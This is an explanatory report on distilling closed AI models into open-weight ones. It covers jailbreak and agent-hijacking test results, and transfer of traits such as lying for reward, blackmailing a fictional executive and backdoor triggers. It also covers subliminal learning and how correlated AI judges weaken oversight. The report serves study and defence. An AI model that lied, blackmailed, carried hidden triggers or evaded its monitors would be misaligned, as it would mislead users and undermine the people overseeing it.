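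$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

This average was lower for unsafe responses, which means that the trained student behaved more like the original student when it wrote them. The two models' internal vectors were also more alike. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the original student and persists through training on the teacher's responses. Their evidence is a correlation, though, and some of it is expected, because training taught the student a new style of refusal, and any refusal in that style will differ from the original model's behaviour.

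The finding still has a practical use. Attack success fell by an average of 28% to 35% on three tests when the method picked whichever of the eight responses had internal vectors least like the original student's. Scores also fell by 8% on grade-school mathematics and 11% on general knowledge, which is more than the "minimal" loss the abstract describes. The method uses only the student's internals, so it would also work with a closed teacher.

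### Government and independent tests of the accused labs' models

CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, tested three DeepSeek models in 2025. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the models gave detailed harmful answers to 95% to 100% of requests that used public jailbreaks, compared with 5% to 12% for American models. NIST reported that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

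Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cybersecurity requests, even when they included a jailbreak. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. But it didn't refuse any of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working exploits without a stated malicious purpose.

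Its successor, GLM-5.3, also went along with such tasks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a test by the security company Irregular, in which the model refused none of 13 simulated cyberattacks and completed three of them at least once. With so few scenarios, the true refusal rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 20%. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that never worked on Claude models with safeguards. These researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, but Irregular's test also suggests that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak.

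CAISI has published preliminary exploit-development scores for Moonshot's Kimi K3, with the American closed models' system-level safeguards turned off. The scores measure skill, not willingness to refuse, and K3's were lower than its general abilities would suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this result to US science adviser Michael Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable. It suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on Claude's replies about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. If so, Anthropic's classifiers may have protected Fable's cybersecurity skills by preventing Moonshot from collecting replies that demonstrated them. The safeguard would then have affected K3 indirectly, by limiting what it could learn, but there is no direct evidence of this.

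### Why is the cause hard to establish?

The accused labs have not released matching versions of their models trained without closed-model text. DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models differ in their base model, the amount of safety work, and the training that followed fine-tuning, such as reinforcement learning on code. Any of these could explain a difference in how often the models refuse requests.

CAISI also tested the models with different safeguards. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no outside filter, while the American closed models had their usual classifiers on. That is the right comparison for estimating what a malicious user could do with each product, but it can't show whether a difference comes from the model itself refusing less or from the missing classifiers. The 2025 tests included one American open-weight model, gpt-oss. If TechRepublic's range of 5% to 12% includes gpt-oss,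 then a model can resist public jailbreaks without a provider's classifiers, and open release alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's results.

American officials accuse both DeepSeek and Zhipu of large-scale distillation, yet CAISI found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested. The amount of safety work each lab did is a more likely explanation for that difference than training on closed-model text, which both labs allegedly did.

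Anthropic's count for Zhipu covers 17 days in June and July 2026. If those days were consecutive, nearly all of them came after GLM-5.2's release on June 16, so the exchanges could have influenced GLM-5.3 but hardly GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 already refused none of CAISI's exploit tasks, so this campaign can't be the origin of that behaviour, though Zhipu may have used other closed-model text earlier.

### What comparison would settle it?

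A developer would need to train several copies of one student that differ only in their extra data:

| Extra training data | What the copy would help to measure |
|---|---|
| None | The student's original refusals |
| An open model's replies to harmless prompts | The effect of any further training |
| A closed model's replies to the same harmless prompts | The effect of using a closed teacher |
| Those replies, plus the closed model's replies to harmful prompts | The benefit of seeing its refusals |
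| The same data with the refusals deleted | The cost of filtering |

Every copy would then go through the same final safety training. A lab could restore refusals at that stage, so each copy would be tested before and after it. The tests should cover plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and agent tasks, because GLM-5.2 did well on the first two and badly on the third. They should also include harmless questions, to identify copies that refuse too much. No copy should have an outside classifier.

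The developer would need a large test set, with about 770 prompts for each copy, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 12% to 17%. They would also need several training runs to make sure the difference wasn't due to chance.

Anthropic could do much of this itself. It has already distilled Claude Opus 4.8 to measure how much coding ability student models gain from that model's reasoning, and it could publish how often those students refuse harmful requests before and after training.

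## Which habits and opinions have open-weight models taken over?

Open-weight models can easily pick up a closed model's writing style, and sometimes they also pick up its name. There is much less evidence that they take over its opinions, and in two experiments the models mostly kept their own opinions on Chinese politics. A resemblance doesn't prove that a lab distilled another company's model, because the web text that every recent model learns from contains closed models' output.

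### Models that give another model's name

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves. In one well-known case, Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to name OpenAI as its developer. iFlytek blamed training data that many companies share. Li and colleagues attributed the misidentifications to hallucination, because these models' output differed too much from that of the models they named. That difference rules out rebranded copies, but a model fine-tuned partly on ChatGPT's replies would also write differently from ChatGPT.

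A much larger survey, the LessWrong post *Who do LLMs self identify as*, asked 190 models short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages, with no system prompt. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in under 1% of its answers. The wrong name was usually ChatGPT or Claude.

When a model gives a wrong name for itself, the consistency of that name is more informative than how often the error occurs. When Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude about 95% to 100% of the time. The Allen Institute's OLMo chat models were just as consistent about ChatGPT, and the institute openly used OpenAI models to make chat data for Olmo 3. Another model, Perceptron Mk1, gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers but spread them over more than a dozen identities, so it probably had no settled name. Claude models also occasionally called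 themselves Qwen or DeepSeek, more likely because of Chinese AI text on the web than because Anthropic distilled Qwen.

Krishna and Jain (2026, *STEMMA*) pressed 16 models harder, with puzzles, role play and up to three follow-up questions. The share of conversations with direct false claims ranged from 0% to 82%, with MiniMax-M2.5 the highest. It fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers trained the later versions more firmly on their own identity, but they call their results correlative. Some of their prompts also practically ask for a guess, such as one that has the model imagine a detective pointing at the organisation that made it.

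Labs can quickly stop a model from claiming to be Claude. In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, Kimi K3 made this claim in 4 of 10 answers on July 17, 2026, and in none of 40 on July 20. A model that gives its own name may therefore still have been trained on Claude's text.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, used a jailbreaking tool to get models to misidentify themselves, and treated the success rate as a measure of distillation. Base models, which have had no chat training, misidentified themselves most often. Qwen2.5-7B falsely named another model in 20.8% of attempts before chat training and 0.1% after it. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rate fell from 28.8% to 8.2%. Lee and colleagues conclude that base models are more heavily distilled. A simpler explanation is that base models learn the names of famous assistants from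 the web and chat training then replaces them. The Llama base model even had a higher rate than DeepSeek-V3 (25%), one of the models that Lee and colleagues found most suspicious.

### Writing style can bring the name with it

The best controlled evidence comes from *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, which used closed teachers. The experimenters collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions, removed every example that mentioned a model or an AI lab, and fine-tuned open models on the rest. They then asked 22 identity questions, eight times each. The table shows how often OLMo-3-32B, a base model, claimed each identity:

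| Who wrote the fine-tuning answers | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 25.6% | 4.0% |
| People | 45.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 54.0% |

The second row shows that a model saying "I am ChatGPT" does not prove distillation. This model claimed to be GPT almost half the time, even though it learned to chat only from human answers. Its pre-training text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times, so "ChatGPT" is close to a default answer when an AI assistant is asked what it is.

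Claude isn't the default answer, so the last two rows need another explanation. According to the experimenters, the base model had already seen both Claude's style and Claude's name on the web, and learning to write in the style brought up the name. When they had another model rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in crude "caveman" English, the effect almost disappeared in two of three students and fell from 66 points to 28 in the third, DeepSeek-V3.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 passed on little of their identity to OLMo. The experimenters ran each combination only once, so small differences may be noise.

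A model that consistently calls itself Claude has probably trained on a lot of Claude-like text, which could have come from Anthropic's API, a reseller's logs, a public data set or the open web. The version names Kimi K3 gives itself don't settle the source either. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* describes tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which K3 gave dated names such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101" as its own. Real Claude models never describe themselves that way, so K3 is unlikely to have learned these names from Claude's answers about itself. Code and configuration files are a more likely source.

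### How similar are the answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from more than 70 closed and open models, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They represented each response's meaning as a vector and measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between vectors, where 1 means the same direction. Across pairs of different models, the average similarity of responses to the same prompt ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max. Jiang and colleagues did not determine the cause, but their possible explanations include shared data and contamination by synthetic text.

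These numbers are less striking against a better baseline. Responses to unrelated prompts score only 0.1 to 0.2, but two answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary, so they score higher even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the original responses and compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the least similar pairs of models.

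Some excess similarity remains. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. But nobody knows how similar people's answers would be. "Time is a river" appeared in 90% of the models' time metaphors, but it is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues crowdsourced human answers but gave up on using them because they suspected AI had written most of them. Developers who buy "human" training data may have the same problem.

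Models that share ideas can still have recognisable writing styles. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written a response. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy was still 88.9% when they shuffled the words, so word choice carries much of the signal. When another model paraphrased the responses, accuracy was 91.4%.

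The researchers also showed that fine-tuning can overwrite these differences. A classifier could tell Llama and Gemma models apart 96.5% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time after both base models had trained on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Guessing would give 50%. In the reverse experiment, which used open teachers, they trained one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's. A classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. Fine-tuning data therefore affect style more than the base model does.

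Inferring a model's teacher from its style is much harder. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the classifier's training, it labelled 82.8% of Grok's responses as ChatGPT's. It also attributed most responses from Claude and Gemini to ChatGPT when those models were left out. The classifier had to choose one of the models it was trained on, and ChatGPT's style may be the most typical. Lee and colleagues had a similar difficulty with Qwen-Max. Its answers were almost as similar to GPT-4o's as those of an earlier GPT-4o version, but when it gave a false identity, it often named Claude.

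### Have opinions and conduct come across too?

*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* compares two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, with Claude and GPT. In five scenarios, the model could earn a reward by lying. In one, a hiring manager wants to hear that the model has finished summarising a document it never received. The experimenters also counted some verbal habits in the answers:

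| Model | Lied, with no system prompt | Honesty phrases like "direct with you" | "Genuinely" | Em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Near 0% | 88% | 92% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Near 0% | 0% | 37% | 92% |
| Kimi K3 | 1% | 11% | 56% | 95% |
| GLM-5.2 | 63–69% | 12% | 28% | 54% |

Kimi K3 was as honest as the two closed models, while the American open-weight models Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B lied in 74% and 87% of trials. K3's honesty could come from distillation from Claude, distillation from GPT, or Moonshot's own safety training. Its style doesn't show which, since K3 uses em dashes as GPT-5.2 does and rarely uses Claude's honesty phrases. On personality questionnaires, K3 matched Claude on seven of eight traits, but GLM came almost as close, so the questionnaires may only measure whether a model acts like a generic polite assistant.

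How often GLM lied depended heavily on its prompt. The rate fell to 22% when the system prompt said "You are Claude", but the Claude name had no clear effect of its own. Other assistant identities, including GLM's own name, lowered the rate to between 20% and 40%, and a prompt containing only the date lowered it to 43%.

The assigned identity had a larger effect on questions about subjects that China censors. GLM gave uncensored answers 17% of the time by default and 85% of the time when given Claude's identity. When GLM was told only that a Western lab had built it, the rate was 62% to 81%, so much of the change may come from the supposed country of origin. Qwen3-235B gave no uncensored answers under any identity. Moonshot's service blocked most of these questions before they reached Kimi, so the test shows little about how Kimi itself would answer.

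The fine-tuning experiment on names tested this more directly. After training on Sonnet 4's everyday answers, Qwen3.5-397B called itself Claude 40.3% of the time, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers. But it still took Beijing's side on sensitive questions far more often than Claude did. In all five of its answers about Taiwan, it called the island an inalienable part of China, whereas Sonnet 4 described its status as contested. The training questions were not about politics, so training on answers that express Claude's political views might have had more effect.

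Neither experiment measures left-right political leaning. The comparison with Kimi on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is only a pilot with four runs per test. Even if a model passed all four, its true failure rate could still be about 50%.

### How a judge passes on its taste

A closed model can also influence a student without writing any of its training responses. A student trained on GPT-4's grades in UltraFeedback, for example, learns what GPT-4 prefers. Suppose the judge's score for a response is

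$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b\,f(y)$$

where $q$ is quality, $f$ is 1 if the response contains a list and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is the judge's fondness for lists. If the judge picks the list 55% of the time when two responses are equally good, $b$ is $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. DPO's ideal student multiplies the odds of a list by

$$e^{\,b/\beta} = e^{\,0.2/0.1} \approx 7.4$$

If a reference model uses lists 30% of the time, the ideal student would use them 76% of the time, even if lists made the answers no better. A preference for length or a particular tone would spread in the same way. Most training doesn't reach this ideal, so the real effect is usually smaller. Length-adjusted win rates correct for a preference for length in a test, but they don't correct the labels that the student learned from.

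Taste matters most when two answers are about equally good. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to rate each of 750 responses, and found that scores from reward models and AI judges matched the human ratings less closely for responses of similar quality and for responses the raters disagreed about. Part of the drop for responses of similar quality is statistical, because correlations shrink when the scores being compared are close together. But a judge that has to rank two equally good answers still produces a label, and DPO trains on that label as it would on any other.

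AI judges also tend to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, according to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which measures how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. The judge doesn't have to recognise its own work to do this, and *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that models systematically fail to identify text they wrote. A student that has learned GPT-4's style may therefore get higher scores than it deserves when a GPT model grades it.

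### What can provenance tests show?

Provenance tests try to identify a student's teacher from the finished model. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that students keep their teacher's grammatical patterns, such as a favourite sequence of adjective, noun and verb. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, built a test called SCOUT on this idea. It replaces each word with its part of speech, counts sequences of three to five, and discards the patterns that all candidate teachers use at similar rates. It then scores each candidate $T$ against the student $S$:

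$$Z(S,T) = \frac{\bar\delta(S,T) - \bar\mu(T)}{\sigma(T)}$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the student's average distance from $T$'s patterns, $\bar\mu$ is the other candidates' average distance from them, and $\sigma$ is the spread of those distances. The candidate with the lowest score is the most likely teacher. Without the correction, a candidate with a very ordinary style would look close to every student.

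Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 12 public models that other groups had built from DeepSeek's distilled students. The original teacher, R1, is an open model, and ten of the 12 had gone through further training without any new R1 text. The table shows how many of the 12 each method traced to R1, using two sets of prompts of each kind:

| Method | Mathematics prompts | Conversation prompts |
|---|---|---|
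| SCOUT, text only | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |
| Earlier grammar classifier, text only | 9 and 9 | 1 and 1 |
| Token probabilities, compared with the model before distillation | 12 and 12 | 0 and 4 |
| The same, compared with an already distilled model | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |

SCOUT also correctly found no R1 influence in the two base models before distillation. SCOUT's results are strong evidence that a teacher's style can survive later training. But these students had learned from a great deal of R1's text, and the trace may be much weaker when a lab mixes a little closed-model text into a large collection.

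SCOUT can choose only among the candidates it is given, and Jang and colleagues warn that it may not distinguish successive versions of a model or models linked by distillation. If a lab trained its model on Kimi's text, and Kimi had been trained on Claude's text, the test might pick either one. A result with no match means only that the current text doesn't single out a candidate. A match doesn't show whether the lab queried the teacher directly, bought transcripts or downloaded a public data set. If a closed model only judged the responses, its sentence patterns might not be in the training data.

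Similarity trees, which group models by their behaviour, also don't show how much similarity to expect from overlapping training data alone, as *TokenPrint* (2026) points out. An investigator needs that baseline to rule out web contamination.

A provider can get stronger evidence by planting a signal in advance. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), students trained on 1,000 responses from a model with a planted fingerprint. When only 50 of these were mathematics examples, a student reproduced the fingerprint on 57 of 100 mathematics prompts, against a detection threshold of 22. Students never reproduced it on general instructions, even when these made up most of their training data, so an investigator has to test the right subject. Watermarks can work in a similar way, because a student may inherit the teacher's slight bias towards certain tokens. *TextSeal* (2026) tested this with an open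 teacher and found that the watermark didn't significantly change how much the student learned. A planted signal rules out chance resemblance, though a student could still have picked it up from web text.

### Good habits and faults spread together

Shared traits are useful when the teacher behaves well, because a small developer can copy its polite conduct without writing examples. But the copying can be shallow, as with the Qwen model that called itself Claude but kept its original answers about Taiwan. Developers should test for the conduct they want instead of inferring it from the model's style.

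The risk is that models with a common source make the same mistakes, which makes them poor checks on one another. Suppose two AI judges each miss 10% of harmful responses. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same response 1% of the time. If the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to

$$0.1^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.055$$

or 5.5%, and a second judge then catches less than half of what the first one misses. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* finds that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as their capabilities grow, so the problem isn't limited to students of one teacher. Choosing judges from different companies is not enough to avoid it. A developer can instead give the candidate judges the same human-checked examples and choose a pair that rarely fail together.

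## Can a student pick up traits that the text does not show?

A student can pick up a trait from text that has no visible connection to it, an effect called subliminal learning. The effect is strong when teacher and student start from the same model, and usually weak or absent when they don't. A closed frontier model and an unrelated open-weight student don't share a starting point, so the effect should be weakest between them. The bigger risk for such a pair is ordinary prose, which can contain faint clues that a filter misses and an unrelated student can still learn from.

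### The original experiments

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. They told the closed model GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers, then fine-tuned a student, also GPT-4.1, on the numbers without that instruction. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

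Harmful traits also transferred. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes teachers that gave answers that seemed malicious. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from the training data, but students trained on the remaining data still gave more unethical and dangerous answers. In the same study, misalignment also passed to students through worked solutions to mathematics problems.

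Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filters had missed meaningful references to the traits. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which trait they came from. That is a good answer for lists of numbers, but code and written reasoning can more easily contain hidden meaning.

### Why the starting point matters

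Cloud and colleagues proved that if teacher and student start from the same parameters, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) restate this theorem in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*.

A short calculation shows why. Let $\pi_0$ be the shared starting model, $d_T$ the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and $g(y)$ the gradient of $\log \pi_0(y \mid x)$. The teacher then gives a response a probability of about $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,(1 + g(y)\cdot d_T)$. Fine-tuning on the teacher's responses with learning rate $\eta$ moves the student, on average, by

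$$d_S = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}[g(y)] \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[g(y)\,(g(y)\cdot d_T)\big]$$

because $g$ averages to zero over the starting model's own responses. The overlap between the two changes is

$$d_T\cdot d_S \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[(g(y)\cdot d_T)^2\big] \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways. This holds whatever the prompts are about.

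In a toy experiment, researchers trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs that had no task. They then trained a student with the same initial weights only to match those three outputs on images of random noise, and it became able to classify digits it had never seen.

The theorem covers a single small step and doesn't give the size of the effect. It also assumes that the student and teacher share a starting point. An unrelated student differs from the teacher in many ways besides $d_T$, and reducing those differences needn't move it towards the trait. The theorem doesn't rule out transfer in that case, but it gives no reason to expect it.

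### How much of a compromised teacher reaches the student?

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured this with two open models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each teaching a copy of itself. They weakened each teacher's refusals by subtracting a "refusal direction" from its internal activity, at several strengths. The weakened teacher then answered harmless prompts drawn from a set of 1,000, and the student trained on the answers. A control student trained on the unweakened teacher's answers to the same prompts. GPT-4.1 judged the results on 100 harmful requests. The transfer ratio is

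$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's attack success} - \text{control student's}}{\text{weakened teacher's attack success} - \text{original teacher's}}$$

| Steering strength | Llama teacher | Qwen teacher | Llama student | Qwen student | Llama τ | Qwen τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
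| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher had almost completely stopped refusing, while the Qwen student became steadily less safe. The control students hardly changed, so fine-tuning on harmless text doesn't explain the difference. But a teacher that has stopped refusing may also answer everyday requests, like the prompts used here, with fewer warnings. König and colleagues removed only broken or repetitive answers, so some of the signal may have been visible in the text. They also didn't test steering in a random direction, which would show whether any disturbance of the teacher has this effect.

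### Does more data make it worse?

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, used number lists, which leave much less room for visible clues. Their main experiments use the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student. In the safety experiment, a system prompt made the teacher "evil", and the students answered 300 open questions:

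| Training data | Unsafe answers, AI judges | Unsafe answers, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Control teacher's numbers | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 examples from the evil teacher | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| 20,000 examples | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| 40,000 examples | 33.7% | 38.0% |

When asked how to make a quick buck, the control student suggested selling unused items, while the students of the evil teacher suggested scams. But on a separate set of harmful requests, the probability of opening with a refusal such as "Sorry" hardly changed, so a developer who checked only refusals would have missed the problem.

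A small pilot can also give misleading results. With 1,000 examples, only 2 of 16 animal preferences showed up more strongly than every alternative, compared with 14 of 16 with 40,000 examples. In the smaller runs, a tiger-loving teacher could produce a student that favoured lions. The number of different examples matters, since Dong and colleagues saw the effect grow with variety even when the total amount of training stayed fixed.

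The training method also affects how strongly a trait transfers. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 25,800 number lists from a copy of the same model that favoured cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time after training with the smallest version of LoRA, which trains a compact add-on instead of all the weights. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. These results are close to worst cases, because Feng and colleagues picked the learning rate that brought out the trait most. At the learning rates that gave the best predictions of unseen number lists, preferences for owls and dogs barely transferred.

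### Does the effect cross between model families?

Several 2026 experiments found no transfer of traits between different model families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether a student would pick up a teacher's preference for an animal by training on numbers the teacher generated. It tried three animals, with OLMo teaching Qwen and Qwen teaching OLMo. In four of the six cases, the student named the animal less often after training than before, and the largest rise was 1.3 points.

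In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.6 teacher to count letters, then had it respond to unrelated everyday instructions. A Qwen3.6 student trained on those responses improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although it reached 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Llama student named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. A Qwen student trained on the same lists named it in 57% to 80% of its answers.

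The most thorough evidence that a shared start isn't strictly necessary comes from Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small open base models, mostly Pythia with 160 million parameters, and trained thousands of students on number lists under many settings. They counted students that gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did:

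| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not the order of pre-training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Neither initial weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Not even an architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance would produce far fewer such students, so traits do transfer between unrelated models, but the effect is usually tiny. The strongest cases among the Pythia models often came after long training that had also damaged the student's general language ability.

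Hiding the probabilities makes it even harder for a student to pick up such traits. Tang and colleagues transferred a preference between different models in 26 of 30 pairs when the teacher scored the student's own text token by token, but a closed service doesn't offer those scores. Dubiński and colleagues found sampled text much less effective than probabilities, even between copies of one model. They gave a Qwen3.5 teacher a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only after a trigger), which made it answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for 90,000 number lists did the same 23.5% of the time. A student trained on text alone reached 17.0% at best, and needed 4.5 million lists to do so. An invented numerical skill didn't transfer through text alone.

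For number lists, then, an unrelated student is less likely to pick up a closed teacher's hidden traits, because the two models have different starting points and the teacher's probabilities are hidden. The first reason no longer applies if the closed service is a fine-tuned version of the open model that the student starts from, and a customer may have no way of knowing whether it is.

### Faint clues in ordinary prose

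Developers rarely buy lists of numbers to train on. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) had open teachers answer 20,000 ordinary prompts, filtered the responses to remove signs of each trait, and trained students from other model families on them.

Qwen3.5-9B often denies facts that the Chinese government disputes. A 3-billion-parameter Llama student learned from its answers after a classifier had removed everything about sensitive Chinese topics, only 4 of the 20,000 examples. The student then denied about 35% of the documented facts, up from about 1% before training. In the closed-teacher experiment on names, by contrast, a Qwen student kept its position on Taiwan, but a model already trained towards a position may be harder to shift than one that has none.

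Google's open model Gemma 4 blackmails a fictional executive in nearly every run of one well-known test. Training on its everyday responses raised the blackmail rate in a Nemotron student from about 5% to 26%, but left a Qwen base model at 0% to 1%. Deleting the role-play prompts, the most likely source of the behavior, didn't help. Replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with a better-behaved model's cut the rate to 8.7%. For Chinese censorship, adding 660 honest answers on the sensitive topics reduced the false denials to about 5%. Good examples on the relevant subject seem to work better than deleting prompts.

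Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports the same difficulty with Gemini, where filtering fine-tuning data "frequently works surprisingly poorly". The cause is still uncertain, but Feng and colleagues found what is probably part of it in a public data set written by a model told to love Catholicism. The original filter had removed every reference that its AI judge flagged, but about one example in 200 still contained words like "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". When they regenerated the data and filtered it with a different judge, students named Catholicism about half as often. Such clues work through their meaning, so any student that understands the language can learn from them, whatever its starting point.

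A student's pre-training can also supply information missing from the teacher's responses. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* used closed teachers. Training on GPT-4o's answers made every base model tested more likely to call itself GPT, except Pythia, whose pre-training text predates ChatGPT.

### What can the buyer of closed-model text check?

Many of the experiments above compare the student with a control student whose teacher lacked the trait. A developer with an open teacher can build that control, question the teacher directly and run it without its system prompt. A customer of a closed model can't inspect the weights or the hidden instructions, and may no longer have access to the version that wrote the stored replies. Someone who bought transcripts can check only the text, where these traits are hardest to find.

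Developers can still inspect the student. The simplest test is to train a second student on another source's answers to the same prompts and compare the two. This is cheap for small models. Conmy spent about $3 generating 20,000 Gemma responses and about $30 training on them. The comparison should use the full data set, since a small sample may not show the trait, and include open-ended tasks as well as direct questions. Many of Feng and colleagues' students named "Qwen" as their favourite animal but kept mentioning their teacher's animal in everyday answers. A developer needs about 1,100 answers from each student to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, such as a rise from 2% to 4%. The test would miss a backdoor unless the prompts happened to include its trigger.

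Behavioural tests find only what the developer thinks to test for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compare a model's internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning, and can identify the subject of the training with simple tools (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*). The developer of a student has both versions of the model, so they can make the same comparison. However, training on a broad collection of chat replies may leave a much less readable trace than training on one subject.

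Egan and colleagues look for an unknown trait in the weights. Their method, STIFLE, fine-tunes the same base model separately on datasets from one teacher that cover different tasks. Skills vary from task to task, but a trait should push the weights in much the same direction each time. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average weight change and $S$ measures how much the changes vary in each direction, the estimated trait direction is

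$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

which favours directions that recur consistently. Removing this direction from Qwen2.5-7B students eliminated their animal preferences with little loss of skill. Exaggerating it made them mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which tells the developer what the trait is.

The experiments used ten datasets of 10,000 examples each, with one fine-tuning run per dataset. Buying 100,000 new replies of 900 tokens each from GPT-6 Astra would cost $4,500 at list price, excluding any hidden reasoning, but a developer could instead make the datasets by dividing an existing collection by subject. Egan and colleagues tested only students that shared their teacher's base model. If the teacher is an unrelated closed model, the most consistent change across datasets might be that the student picks up the teacher's writing style, and a trait that appears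 only in some contexts might go undetected.
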